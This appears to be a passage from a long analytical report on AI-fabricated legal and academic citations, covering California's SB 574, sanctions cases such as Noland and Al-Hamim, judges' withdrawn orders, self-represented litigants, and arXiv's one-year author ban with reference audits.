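The bill's citation rule is more useful. It bars court filings from containing any citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified", including one from generative AI. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* that the law firm Holland & Knight reads the rule as also covering citations from associates, paralegals and old briefs.

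An earlier version of SB 574 required the attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* shows that legislators deleted "read" and changed "the attorney" to "an attorney". The second change seems to let one responsible lawyer check citations for the whole team, so five lawyers in a case like *Lexos* would not have to repeat the same work. Deleting "read" is harder to defend because it may encourage lawyers to argue that running a citation through software counts as personal verification.

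Farella objected in May that requiring personal verification would prevent the signing lawyer from leaving citation checks to junior staff and could make legal services more expensive. This is a fair concern where a junior lawyer or paralegal can do the checks well. A possible compromise would be to let them find the relevant passages and require the responsible lawyer to read only those before signing.

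The citation rule also appears to have a drafting problem, because it sits in a section that excludes discovery motions. A similar exclusion in Rule 11 kept Judge Manasco from using that rule in *Johnson v. Dunn*. A California lawyer who used AI for a discovery motion would still have to take reasonable steps to verify the output, but one who copied a bad citation from an old brief would not violate either provision.

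The other problem is that the bill could change which fines clients face. California law protects clients from fines for their lawyers' unwarranted legal arguments, which it identifies by paragraph number. ComplexDiscovery noticed that the bill puts the new citation rule under that number without updating the reference. If the law is read literally, clients would gain protection from fines for unverified citations and lose it for unwarranted legal arguments.

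Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called the bill largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules, but Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law* argues that court rules and ethics opinions vary too much and lack the force of a statute. The personal verification rule does add a definite task, which replaces arguments about whether an inquiry was reasonable. The case for uniformity is weaker, because if the State Bar's proposals also pass, California lawyers will have a statute, comments on the conduct rules and advisory guidance that describe overlapping duties in different words.

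### Does mentioning AI weaken the duty for other sources?

Midpage, which sells an AI legal research tool, objected to the end of California's proposed comment on candor. That passage says the duty to verify citations includes authorities "generated or assisted by artificial intelligence or other technological tools". Midpage argued that singling out AI could imply a weaker duty for citations from other sources, and would draw attention to the choice of tool rather than whether the lawyer checked. It suggested saying that the duty applies "regardless of how the authority was identified".

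The company has a commercial interest in rules that don't make AI sound dangerous, but its wording is better. The objection is still fairly weak against this particular comment, because the word "including" makes AI citations examples of a broader duty. A lawyer who argued that he could skip checking a paralegal's citations would probably lose. The State Bar's committee kept the wording after the first comment period.

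The objection is stronger against rules that apply only to AI output. In 2026, Connecticut's judges adopted a rule requiring independent verification of the citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. A busy lawyer could easily conclude from the rule that other citations need no checking, though a judge should reject that claim because Connecticut lawyers still have general duties to the court.

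The best argument for mentioning AI is that some people still don't know how convincing its false citations can be. Someone who reads only that authorities must be "accurately cited" may think a complete, properly formatted reference is enough. In her *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn called California's proposals a good start and wanted them to also warn lawyers about deepfaked evidence.

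Texas found a good way to give this warning without limiting the duty to filings prepared with AI. Its proposed rule requires verification of every filing. The official comment explains that AI has increased the risk of fabricated authorities, but adds that verification matters "regardless of whether artificial intelligence was used". A lawyer who copied a citation from a ten-year-old brief would still have to check it.

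## Noland v. Land of the Free and two withdrawn court orders: what opponents and judges must check

The early version of SB 574 would have required a California lawyer to have "personally read and verified" every citation. The same words appear in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, which the California Court of Appeal published in September 2025 as a warning to lawyers. The lawyer who signed the briefs in *Noland* had checked nothing, and opposing counsel apparently did not notice any problem. The judges found the false citations themselves, as the Sixth Circuit later did in *Farris* before issuing its show-cause order.

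Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued two property owners over unpaid wages and commissions and lost without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, wrote first drafts of the appeal briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI systems to look for errors. He then filed the enhanced versions without reading them. Twenty-one of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and the reply brief had many more. Most of the cited cases were real, but a few did not exist.

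The quotations made a hopeless argument look well supported. Noland mainly argued that the trial judge should not have considered the defendants' second, almost identical motion for summary judgment. Her brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* as explaining why the law forbids such repeat motions, but *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment. California's Supreme Court had already held in *Le Francois v. Goel* (2005) that judges may reconsider their own earlier rulings.

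The court ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000 and sent its opinion to the State Bar. It set what it called a conservative amount because he had expressed remorse and said his conduct was unintentional. It rejected his excuse that he hadn't known AI invents sources, noting that courts and the press had discussed the problem for several years. The judges could have dismissed the appeal, but they considered Noland's arguments because nothing suggested that she knew about the fabrications. They rejected those arguments.

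### Did the defendants have to check Noland's brief?

The defendants asked the court to make Noland's side pay all their legal fees for the appeal. The court refused because the defendants' lawyers had not alerted it to the false citations, which they seemed to have learned of only from its show-cause order, and had not filed a sworn statement of the fees.

LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggested that this may be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers must detect and report an opponent's fake citations. The court announced no such duty and didn't criticize the defendants' lawyers for breaking one, so Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) goes too far in reading the court as having decided that detection is best practice. The court also awarded the defendants their ordinary appeal costs, which normally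 exclude lawyers' fees. The missing statement of fees might have been enough to defeat their request for lawyers' fees anyway.

So the court in *Noland* withheld a reward, and even that is slightly odd. Courts award fees to compensate a party for answering a frivolous appeal, and these defendants had to answer it whether or not they spotted the fake quotations. Denying them fees makes more sense as an incentive for other lawyers to check for fake quotations.

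Opponents have a real but modest incentive to check citations. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and 5% of opposing briefs contain false quotations. Searching for the exact words of 23 quotations, at a minute each, costs about $153 a brief, or $3,100 for every bad brief found. Reading all the sources, at ten minutes each, raises the cost per bad brief to about $31,000. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. An award like that would cover either check, but the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. In a Massachusetts insurance case, the limit was $10,000, which would cover only the quick search (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

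A better reason to check is that the client might otherwise lose to law that doesn't exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order that relied on two fictitious cases, and the state's Court of Appeals threw it out. A lawyer therefore probably owes it to the client to check the authorities that matter most to the other side's argument. In *Noland*, those might not have included *Schimmel*, because a lawyer who knew *Le Francois* could win the appeal without reading it.

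A general duty to check every citation in an opponent's brief would be a mistake. It would make one client pay for work that the other client's lawyer had promised to do, and lawyers who signed briefs carelessly could argue that their opponents shared the blame. A duty to report fabricated cases is easier to justify. A lawyer who has found one can tell the court in a short letter, and if the lawyer says nothing, the judge is left to search for the case or rely on it.

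Clients on both sides did badly in *Noland*. The $10,000 sanction went to the court, so the defendants had to pay their own lawyers for an appeal the court called frivolous. Noland seems to have known nothing about the fake quotations, but she lost, and the losing party usually owes the winner's appeal costs.

### When both sides file nonexistent cases

Opposing lawyers are an even weaker safeguard when they don't check their own work. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a contract dispute, out-of-state lawyers drafted both sides' briefs. Judge Sharion Aycock of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi could not find six of the cases cited. The city's lawyers cited four of them and Tom Withers's lawyers cited two. One had a case number containing "SA", the initials that mark Aycock's cases. All four lawyers said they first learned from her show-cause order that their filings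 cited false cases.

Both drafters had used specialist legal software. Withers's lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, had used a drafting program called First Drafts. The city's lawyer, Kathryn Williams, had used a research tool. By her first account, it covered the states where her firm usually practiced, which didn't include Mississippi. She ignored her firm's policy requiring lawyers to verify the tool's output. Neither local lawyer had read the briefs, and one had let Williams add his signature to filings he hadn't seen.

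On June 8, 2026, Aycock fined Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500 and barred both from appearing in her court for two years. She fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each, removed them from the case, and referred all four to their bar authorities. Two months after apologizing to Aycock at a hearing, Wilson cited more nonexistent cases in a filing in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

The clients lost their trial date in March 2026 and then their lawyers. Aycock gave them 60 days to find new ones and said she would dismiss the case if Withers neither hired a lawyer nor chose to represent himself. She recognized the hardship but held that the misconduct was serious enough to outweigh it. Removing the drafters was reasonable. Removing Withers's local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, is harder to justify, because by then she had organized a review of every citation filed for him and was probably the least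 likely to let another bad one through.

### The orders that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew

Judges also sign documents full of citations, and people have to obey those documents. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors introduced by junior staff.

In an opinion dated June 30, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that were not in the documents it cited. It also quoted words that were not in the decisions it cited, and said that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. A defense lawyer listed the errors in a letter on July 22, which Senator Grassley (2025), chair of the Judiciary Committee, described when he demanded an explanation. Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23 and issued a new one in August that reached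 the same result.

Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers banned this, but he had told staff about the ban only orally.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and universities. His order of July 20 named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It quoted phrases that do not appear in the law, such as "institutional bias", and cited declarations from four people who the Fifth Circuit later said "may not even exist" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI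 search tool, to help draft the order from documents on the court's docket.

The two judges gave almost the same account of how the errors got through. Each said his chambers normally subjected every opinion to several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that someone had posted an early draft to the docket by mistake. Neither explained how this happened or said whether he had read the draft himself. If Wingate had read his, he should have been able to notice the extra plaintiffs without any legal research.

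The explanation also doesn't account for Wingate's corrected order, which still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent case attributed to another federal appeals court. The legal technology writer Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. In his letter that October, Wingate described the original mistakes as failures to confirm information, not errors in "core legal reasoning", and didn't mention *Cousins*.

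### A ban or printed cases

Neals responded with a written ban on generative AI for legal research or drafting, and said he had strengthened review in his chambers. A written rule helps a new intern who might have missed or forgotten an oral one. But this intern had also broken the law school's policy, and a ban is hard to enforce when nobody can see which tool someone used. Neals noted that ordinary research tools now include AI features that staff can't avoid, so the ban depends on a distinction between research and drafting tools that an intern may find hard to make.

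Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing is the better remedy for fabricated cases, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It works whether the citation came from Perplexity, a clerk's memory or a party's brief, and the judge can see whether any cases are missing. Printing the cases cited in the corrected order would have shown that *Cousins* was missing.

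But it would not have caught the worst errors in the first order, because they concerned the parties, the evidence and the wording of the law. Two of the errors in *CorMedix* were also false statements about what the defendants had said. A judge's staff should attach the pages of the record and the statute that an order relies on, along with the cases, and someone still has to read them.

Both judges said their old procedures failed because a draft reached the docket without going through them, and both remedies can also fail this way. The person who files orders could guard against this by refusing any order that arrives without the second clerk's signature and the attached sources.

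### Rules for courts' own use of AI

The federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's first order. According to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance is that judges should not delegate core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and should be extremely careful about using it on novel legal questions. Users should independently verify everything AI produces and remain accountable for the work. The guidance also suggests that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and that courts consider defining which tasks approved tools may perform.

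These are recommendations. The judiciary has not published the guidance itself, and nothing seems to have replaced it. In September 2026, Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, said the task force had prepared 30 recommendations and that more work could follow over the next year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. Thomas also said that three appeals courts use AI to screen filings, but for compliance with procedural and technical requirements.

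California's courts have a firmer rule. Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court required every state court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on it by December 15, 2025. The policy must require people to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material, but this requirement covers judges only in work other than deciding cases. For their rulings, where a false citation does the most harm, a separate, nonbinding standard says judges "should" verify such material.

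California's rule is public, and so is the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* from the judiciary of England and Wales, which covers how judges use AI and what safeguards apply. A litigant who suspects an AI error needs to know what checks the court has promised. The US judiciary has little reason to keep general advice about verification private.

### Who holds a judge to account?

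Rule 11 applies to people who present papers to a court, so it doesn't cover a judge's own orders. In practice, the losing party checks first, because it has a much stronger reason than the winner to read the ruling closely. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check every adverse decision for hallucinations, since this is cheaper than an appeal. This is good advice, but a lawyer who complains may have to keep appearing before the same judge, and a litigant without a lawyer may not know how to look up the cases.

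The next check is an appeal. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit canceled Wingate's later, longer-lasting order against the DEI law and sent the case to a different judge. It cited the fabrications in the first order, *Cousins* in the corrected one, and misreadings of Supreme Court decisions. According to Arrington, the court called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The court rarely reassigns cases, and this is the most serious response to a judge's AI errors reported in 2026. Still, it took fifteen months, and the court did not sanction Wingate.

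The people who challenged the law bore much of the harm. Mississippi can enforce it again, although the Fifth Circuit didn't decide whether it is constitutional. The challengers might have lost the order anyway, because the court also found ordinary legal errors. But at the hearing, an appeals judge had asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations hadn't influenced the decision (Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). Once a judge has signed an order containing fabricated material, even a party with a good case may be unable to remove that doubt.

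Grassley's letters produced the fullest explanations. Wingate had refused in August 2025 to explain his order, and both judges confirmed the use of AI only after the senator wrote to them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* records that he then praised them for acknowledging their mistakes. But Congress is poorly suited to supervising citations regularly. It can directly penalize a federal judge only through impeachment, and politicians could use such inquiries to pressure judges whose rulings they dislike.

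Anyone can also file a misconduct complaint under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act, and the judges who handle it can censure a colleague or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. These judges must dismiss complaints that directly concern the merits of a ruling. It is unclear how they would treat a complaint that a judge had signed an order without checking whether the cases it cited existed.

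Appeals judges are also watching AI use that hasn't led to known errors. In a February 2026 opinion in a Texas election case, the Fifth Circuit commented on the trial judge's newspaper interview about using AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The court wasn't sure the interview concerned that case. Such remarks may discourage judges from talking openly about using AI, which would make errors harder to trace.

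A more useful reform would be to keep withdrawn orders public as evidence of the errors. Wingate removed his first order from public view and declined to restore it, saying that people without lawyers might cite it by mistake. The Fifth Circuit could read it only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. Lawyers have no comparable power to take a bad brief off the docket. A court could address Wingate's concern by leaving the order on the public docket with "withdrawn" stamped on every page and a note listing the errors.

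## Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone: people who lack the means to check

Judge Wingate feared that self-represented litigants would cite his withdrawn order by mistake. They account for most of the US cases in which courts have found AI fabrications. Courts generally hold them to the same rules as lawyers, although many have no legal database, have no legal training and cannot afford a lawyer. In December 2024, the Colorado Court of Appeals considered for the first time how to treat a self-represented litigant who had cited fabricated cases.

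### A tenant's eight fake cases

Alim Al-Hamim sued his landlords, saying that cat urine had stained his apartment's carpet and that the smell remained after cleaning. He lost without a trial and appealed without a lawyer. His opening brief cited eight cases that do not exist, along with real ones. The judges couldn't find the eight, so they ordered him to send complete copies or explain why they should not sanction him. He admitted that he had used AI to help prepare the brief, that the cases were fake and that he had "failed to inspect the brief."

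In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC*, the court made no finding on what Al-Hamim had known about AI. Lipinsky (2024) accepted that a self-represented litigant may not realize that a chatbot can answer a legal question confidently and wrongly. But he added that ignorance would not excuse Al-Hamim from the court's rules, and that newspapers across the country had reported *Mata* more than a year before Al-Hamim filed his brief.

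The judges decided not to sanction Al-Hamim. He had apologized and accepted responsibility, the record showed no earlier fake citations, and no Colorado appeals court had ruled on the question before. His landlords had neither alerted the court to the fake cases nor asked for their legal fees. But the judges refused to let him file a corrected brief, and he lost the appeal. Real citations probably wouldn't have saved it, because he never alleged in his complaint that the carpet had stopped him from using any room.

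### Ferris v. Amazon

In April 2025, Judge Michael Mills ordered a self-represented plaintiff in Mississippi to pay Amazon's costs of responding to fabricated citations (*Ferris v. Amazon*, summarized in the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of court rulings on AI). Ferris had cited one nonexistent case in his complaint. After Amazon pointed this out, he filed a motion with six more. At the hearing he admitted using AI and then read out a statement that AI had drafted. Mills found that he had violated Rule 11 but let the case continue.

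Ferris had much less excuse than Al-Hamim because he filed the six fake cases after learning about the first. Mills went further a month later in *Newbern v. Desoto County School District*. He dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's federal claims, partly as a sanction, because he thought she had deliberately made up cases when she couldn't find real ones.

### Who gets caught

The best breakdown of the US cases is Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* She downloaded Charlotin's database on October 9, 2025, and selected the US cases involving lawyers or paralegals. After removing a duplicate and two mislabeled cases, she had 114, with court orders dating back to June 2023. She read the orders to identify the lawyers at fault and looked up the size of their firms.

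The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices and another 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers, so about 90% were solo or small practices. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. Pfefferkorn sometimes guessed that a lawyer worked alone, for example when the lawyer had no website, and some of her cases involved suspected rather than proven AI use.

She also counted, but did not analyze, 160 US cases in the same download that involved self-represented litigants. They made up about 58% of the two groups combined. The share was similar in April 2026, when a tracker cited in a revised version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) listed 803 self-represented litigants in 1,345 incidents, or about 60%. That tracker is probably Charlotin's, which also covers other countries. Liu and colleagues found that the self-represented share had risen every year.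 But it varies by place. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted only six self-represented litigants among 13 cases in New York's state courts. It is unclear whether the share of small firms has changed since Pfefferkorn's analysis.

These figures show who gets caught, but a researcher would also need to know how many filings each group makes to tell who is more careless. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented people brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases. Combined with Pfefferkorn's 58%, that share would make them about seven times as likely as represented parties to appear in the database. But ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* puts their share of all new federal civil suits and appeals at about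 a third, which reduces the ratio to less than three. Self-representation is even more common in state courts, which handle most US litigation, so the difference could disappear there.

The same problem affects the figures on small firms. If small firms file 90% of the papers that lawyers submit, we'd expect them to account for 90% of the cases even if they were as careful as larger firms. Self-represented litigants may also be easier to catch, because judges screen their complaints more closely and their opponents often have lawyers with Westlaw.

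There is also no good count of how many filings AI helped to write. Shah and Levy's detection software flagged 18% of the complaints they sampled from early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California. But it also reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

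### What it takes to check a case without a lawyer

PACER, the official database of federal court records, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues write that commercial services routinely charge up to $100 a search. CourtListener is free but lacked about 10% of the citations in the pre-ChatGPT briefs the researchers checked. At that rate, someone checking a brief with 20 genuine citations would fail to find two on average and have an 88% chance of failing to find at least one. Two paid searches at $100 each would cost about half the $405 fee for filing a federal lawsuit.

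This barrier only partly explains the fake citations in Al-Hamim's brief. All eight gave a volume and page in the printed reports, which are easier to look up for free than Westlaw numbers. A few minutes on CourtListener would probably have raised doubts about most of them, but he would have had to know that he should check.

Most warnings about fabricated citations appear in bar opinions, training courses and legal news, which people outside the profession have little reason to read. Lipinsky addressed his warning to self-represented litigants as well as lawyers, but few people without legal training are likely to come across a 23-page appeals court opinion. Many of those who need the warning are also new to the courts. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analyzed self-represented plaintiffs' complaints and found that those with signs of AI drafting were more likely to come from people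 with no earlier case in the sample. These complaints also contained more citations, so there was more to check. Courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others. AI may not have caused the difference, since people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it.

Finding a case is also easier than judging whether it helps. In a real 1976 decision, a New York judge ruled for a tenant who had moved out because of the smell of cat urine. Lipinsky cited it as a contrast, because that tenant had suffered nausea and burning eyes and had also put up with leaks and rusty water. Al-Hamim could have found and read the whole decision and still thought that it would win his case.

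People without legal training may also get worse answers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that everyday wording leads models to fabricate more, and that a model may accept a user's mistaken idea of the law and build on it. This is plausible, but the paper assumes it without testing it.

### Does a duty require the ability to perform it?

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. On this view, a court that fines a tenant for failing to read a case he couldn't open, after a warning he never saw, is punishing him for being unable to afford a lawyer. The fine also can't deter people who don't know that AI invents cases. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes a related objection to Shah and Levy's paper, that treating these litigants as a burden on the courts blames them for using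 the one resource they can afford.

One reply is that a fake case does the same harm whoever files it. The other side must pay someone to look for it, and the judge has less time for other cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny* (2026) describes companies spending money to check whether the authorities in polished filings from self-represented litigants exist. A bank can absorb that cost, but another opponent might be an individual with no more money than the person suing.

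Lipinsky answered that someone who "chooses to rely upon his own understanding" of the law must accept the consequences of his mistakes. This isn't very persuasive when applied to people who represent themselves because they can't pay a lawyer. A better answer is that nobody has to cite a case they haven't read. A federal complaint mainly needs facts, and since *Haines v. Kerner* (1972) judges have had to read filings by self-represented litigants generously. So a litigant who can't find a case can usually leave it out.

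Leaving cases out is harder on appeal, because Colorado's rules require an opening brief to cite the authorities it relies on. Lipinsky faulted Al-Hamim for citing none to show that his apartment was uninhabitable. But a brief that cites the housing statute and one case the tenant has read is better than one with eight fake cases. Almost anyone can follow the rule "cite only what you have opened" once they know about it, so lack of access is a weak excuse for citing an unread case. Not knowing the rule is a fairly good excuse, at least the first time, but Ferris could no longer claim it when he filed his motion.

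The reply about harm is a better argument for compensation than for punishment. Missouri's Court of Appeals has roughly followed this distinction. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), it dismissed a self-represented litigant's appeal, which had also broken several other rules, and ordered him to pay his opponent $10,000 because the appeal was frivolous. Seven months later, in *Jones v. Simploy*, it only warned a woman who had cited fake cases in an unemployment claim. Charlotin quotes the court's explanation that the state didn't have to pay outside lawyers to respond.

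Rule 11 can accommodate these differences because it requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances". Florida requires filers, including those without lawyers, to promise unconditionally that the authorities they cite exist, so judges must make any allowances when they choose the sanction.

### Free case law, warnings and clerks

Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to all case law. They point to Canada, where the nonprofit database CanLII covers every court and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. One Canadian tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but American judges can't fairly assume that checking is so easy.

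But free access alone doesn't solve the problem. Charlotin's database lists self-represented litigants in Canada who cited fabricated cases, including one who cited four in a 2024 dispute with Lloyd's Register. They had free access to cases through CanLII and either didn't know they should use it or didn't bother. Free access is still worth having because it would remove the best excuse for not checking and would help small law firms.

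Plain warnings would cost less and could start sooner. Liu and colleagues want courts to add advice on AI to the help they already give people without lawyers. The best place for a warning is probably the complaint form or the page where people upload their documents, since everyone filing has to look at one of them. It could say that AI invents cases that look real, link to a free database, and tell people to leave out any case they can't find and read. Chatbots could show the same message whenever they cite a case, which would reach people before they finish a draft.

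It is unclear how much this would reduce false citations. Telling people that a case is fake doesn't seem to be enough. In a Wisconsin appeal, a credit union pointed out that Mehlhorn, its self-represented opponent, had cited nonexistent cases. She replied by citing eight new cases, four of which also appeared to be fictitious. Ferris did much the same. Perhaps neither knew how to look up a case, so a warning should explain how.

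Court clerks could also check citations when a filing arrives. Self-represented people filed 41,490 federal lawsuits in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). If each complaint cited ten cases and a clerk took a minute to look up each one, the work would take about 6,900 hours a year, or 74 hours for each of the 94 federal trial courts. Courts could handle that workload, even if later filings multiplied it several times. Reading the cases, at ten minutes each, would take ten times as long.

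A clerk who reports only that a case is missing isn't giving legal advice or taking sides, particularly if the court checks lawyers' citations too. The litigant could then remove the case before the other side paid anyone to look for it. The main drawback is that some people would stop checking and wait for the clerk's list, which wouldn't include real cases that don't support the argument.

### Lighter penalties for a first mistake

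Many judges are already lenient about a first mistake. Most of the self-represented Americans in Charlotin's entries for the second half of 2024 received a warning or no sanction, and a Texas federal court told one to refile without the fake citations. *Community Service Ordered For Pro Se Plaintiff's Use Of AI, Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a Florida judge ordered a plaintiff to do 10 hours of community service for 11 fake citations and to certify that he had checked any AI output in future filings. Community service is a sensible penalty for someone who can't pay a fine, although it does nothing for the opponent.

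Fines are becoming more common. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that by March 2026, US courts had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants over AI use, more than half since December. The largest penalty was more than $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that fake citations are often only one factor, and that many of these people are also vexatious litigants, who repeatedly bring abusive cases.

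Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising penalties without making it easier to check, people without lawyers may stop using AI altogether. That would be a loss for someone using it to understand a court form or put events in order, neither of which requires citations. A court could avoid this by striking the fake cases the first time, considering the rest of the filing and explaining how to check. If the litigant cited fake cases again, the court could order them to pay the other side's costs.

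For this to work, judges need to know whether a mistake is the litigant's first. In October 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi barred a self-represented defendant named Okorie from starting new cases in much of the region without permission. Ropes & Gray notes that other courts had already admonished or sanctioned him for hallucinated cases. A judge can search Charlotin's database for a litigant's name, but the database won't include a fake citation that an earlier court struck without writing about it.

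## arXiv's one-year ban: authors, reviewers and archives

arXiv is a free archive where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review. Under a policy it announced in May 2026, it can bar every listed author from posting for a year if a single paper contains a fabricated reference. Courts are often more lenient with people who don't have lawyers, letting them off with a warning the first time they cite a fake case.

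### How the ban works

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, set out the policy in posts on X on May 14. He wrote that every author takes full responsibility for the whole paper, including anything AI generated. The ban applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a language model's output. According to Research Information, his examples were fabricated references and stray chatbot comments, such as a note to fill in a table with the real numbers. Researchers may still use language models to prepare their papers.

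After the one-year ban, arXiv will post the author's papers only if a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" has accepted them first. A writer at the blog Economist Writing Every Day pointed out that this is essentially a lifetime ban on posting preprints, the versions researchers share before peer review. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). He said suspended authors could ask for reinstatement, and that the peer-review condition would apply "in a number of cases" and typically end after three accepted papers.

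The milder version is more reasonable, but authors may struggle to find out which version applies. Until recently, arXiv had no standard penalty for unchecked AI output, and Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was publicizing the new one as a deterrent. Yet Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that the announcement was a thread on X, not a formal page on arXiv's site. A researcher who doesn't follow Dietterich could easily miss it.

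Moderators have to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it before an author's ban takes effect, according to The Next Web. Authors can appeal, and Dietterich told Nature that the moderators would consider their appeals. It is unclear whether anyone who wasn't involved in the original decision hears them.

### Estimating how many references are false

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that the policy "undoubtedly follows" from Yin's audit of 111 million references. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, co-authored the audit.

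The 2.5 million papers in the audit date from 2020 to 2025 and came from arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN, and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers. Software extracted the title of each cited work and searched for it in two large indexes, finding matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic references, such as websites, and repaired badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, and the researchers searched for those on Google Scholar.

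A reference that still has no match may be real, because indexes miss some obscure works and software garbles some titles. The researchers therefore measured the share of references that went unmatched before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and treated any later excess as fabricated. Suppose 1% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025. In a batch of 100,000 references from 2025, the method would attribute 400 of the 1,400 unmatched ones to language models, without identifying which 400.

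The estimates for August 2025 were:

| Archive | Share of references fabricated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The total of 146,932 for 2025 is an extrapolation from the trend up to August. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Yin suggests that AI search tools and research assistants, which can supply citations automatically, may explain the delay.

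Language models are the most likely main cause of the rise in the unmatched rate after 2022, though something else, such as more citations to obscure sources, could have raised it. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more excess references, and the same was true of individual papers.

The size of the problem is less certain. Tay summarizes another audit of PubMed Central, which Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in papers from 2023 to early 2026, only about half of what Yin estimated for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* team tried to verify only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper would often lack, and this probably explains part of the gap. Both audits still found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* figures, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023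 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

### A few false references in many papers

Most of the affected papers contained only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Yin concludes that a small number of terrible papers can't explain the increase.

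This is convincing for arXiv but less so for SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by two percentage points. SSRN papers in the audit cite about 64 works on average. If the worst papers had reference lists of that length, they would contain at least half of SSRN's estimated false references.

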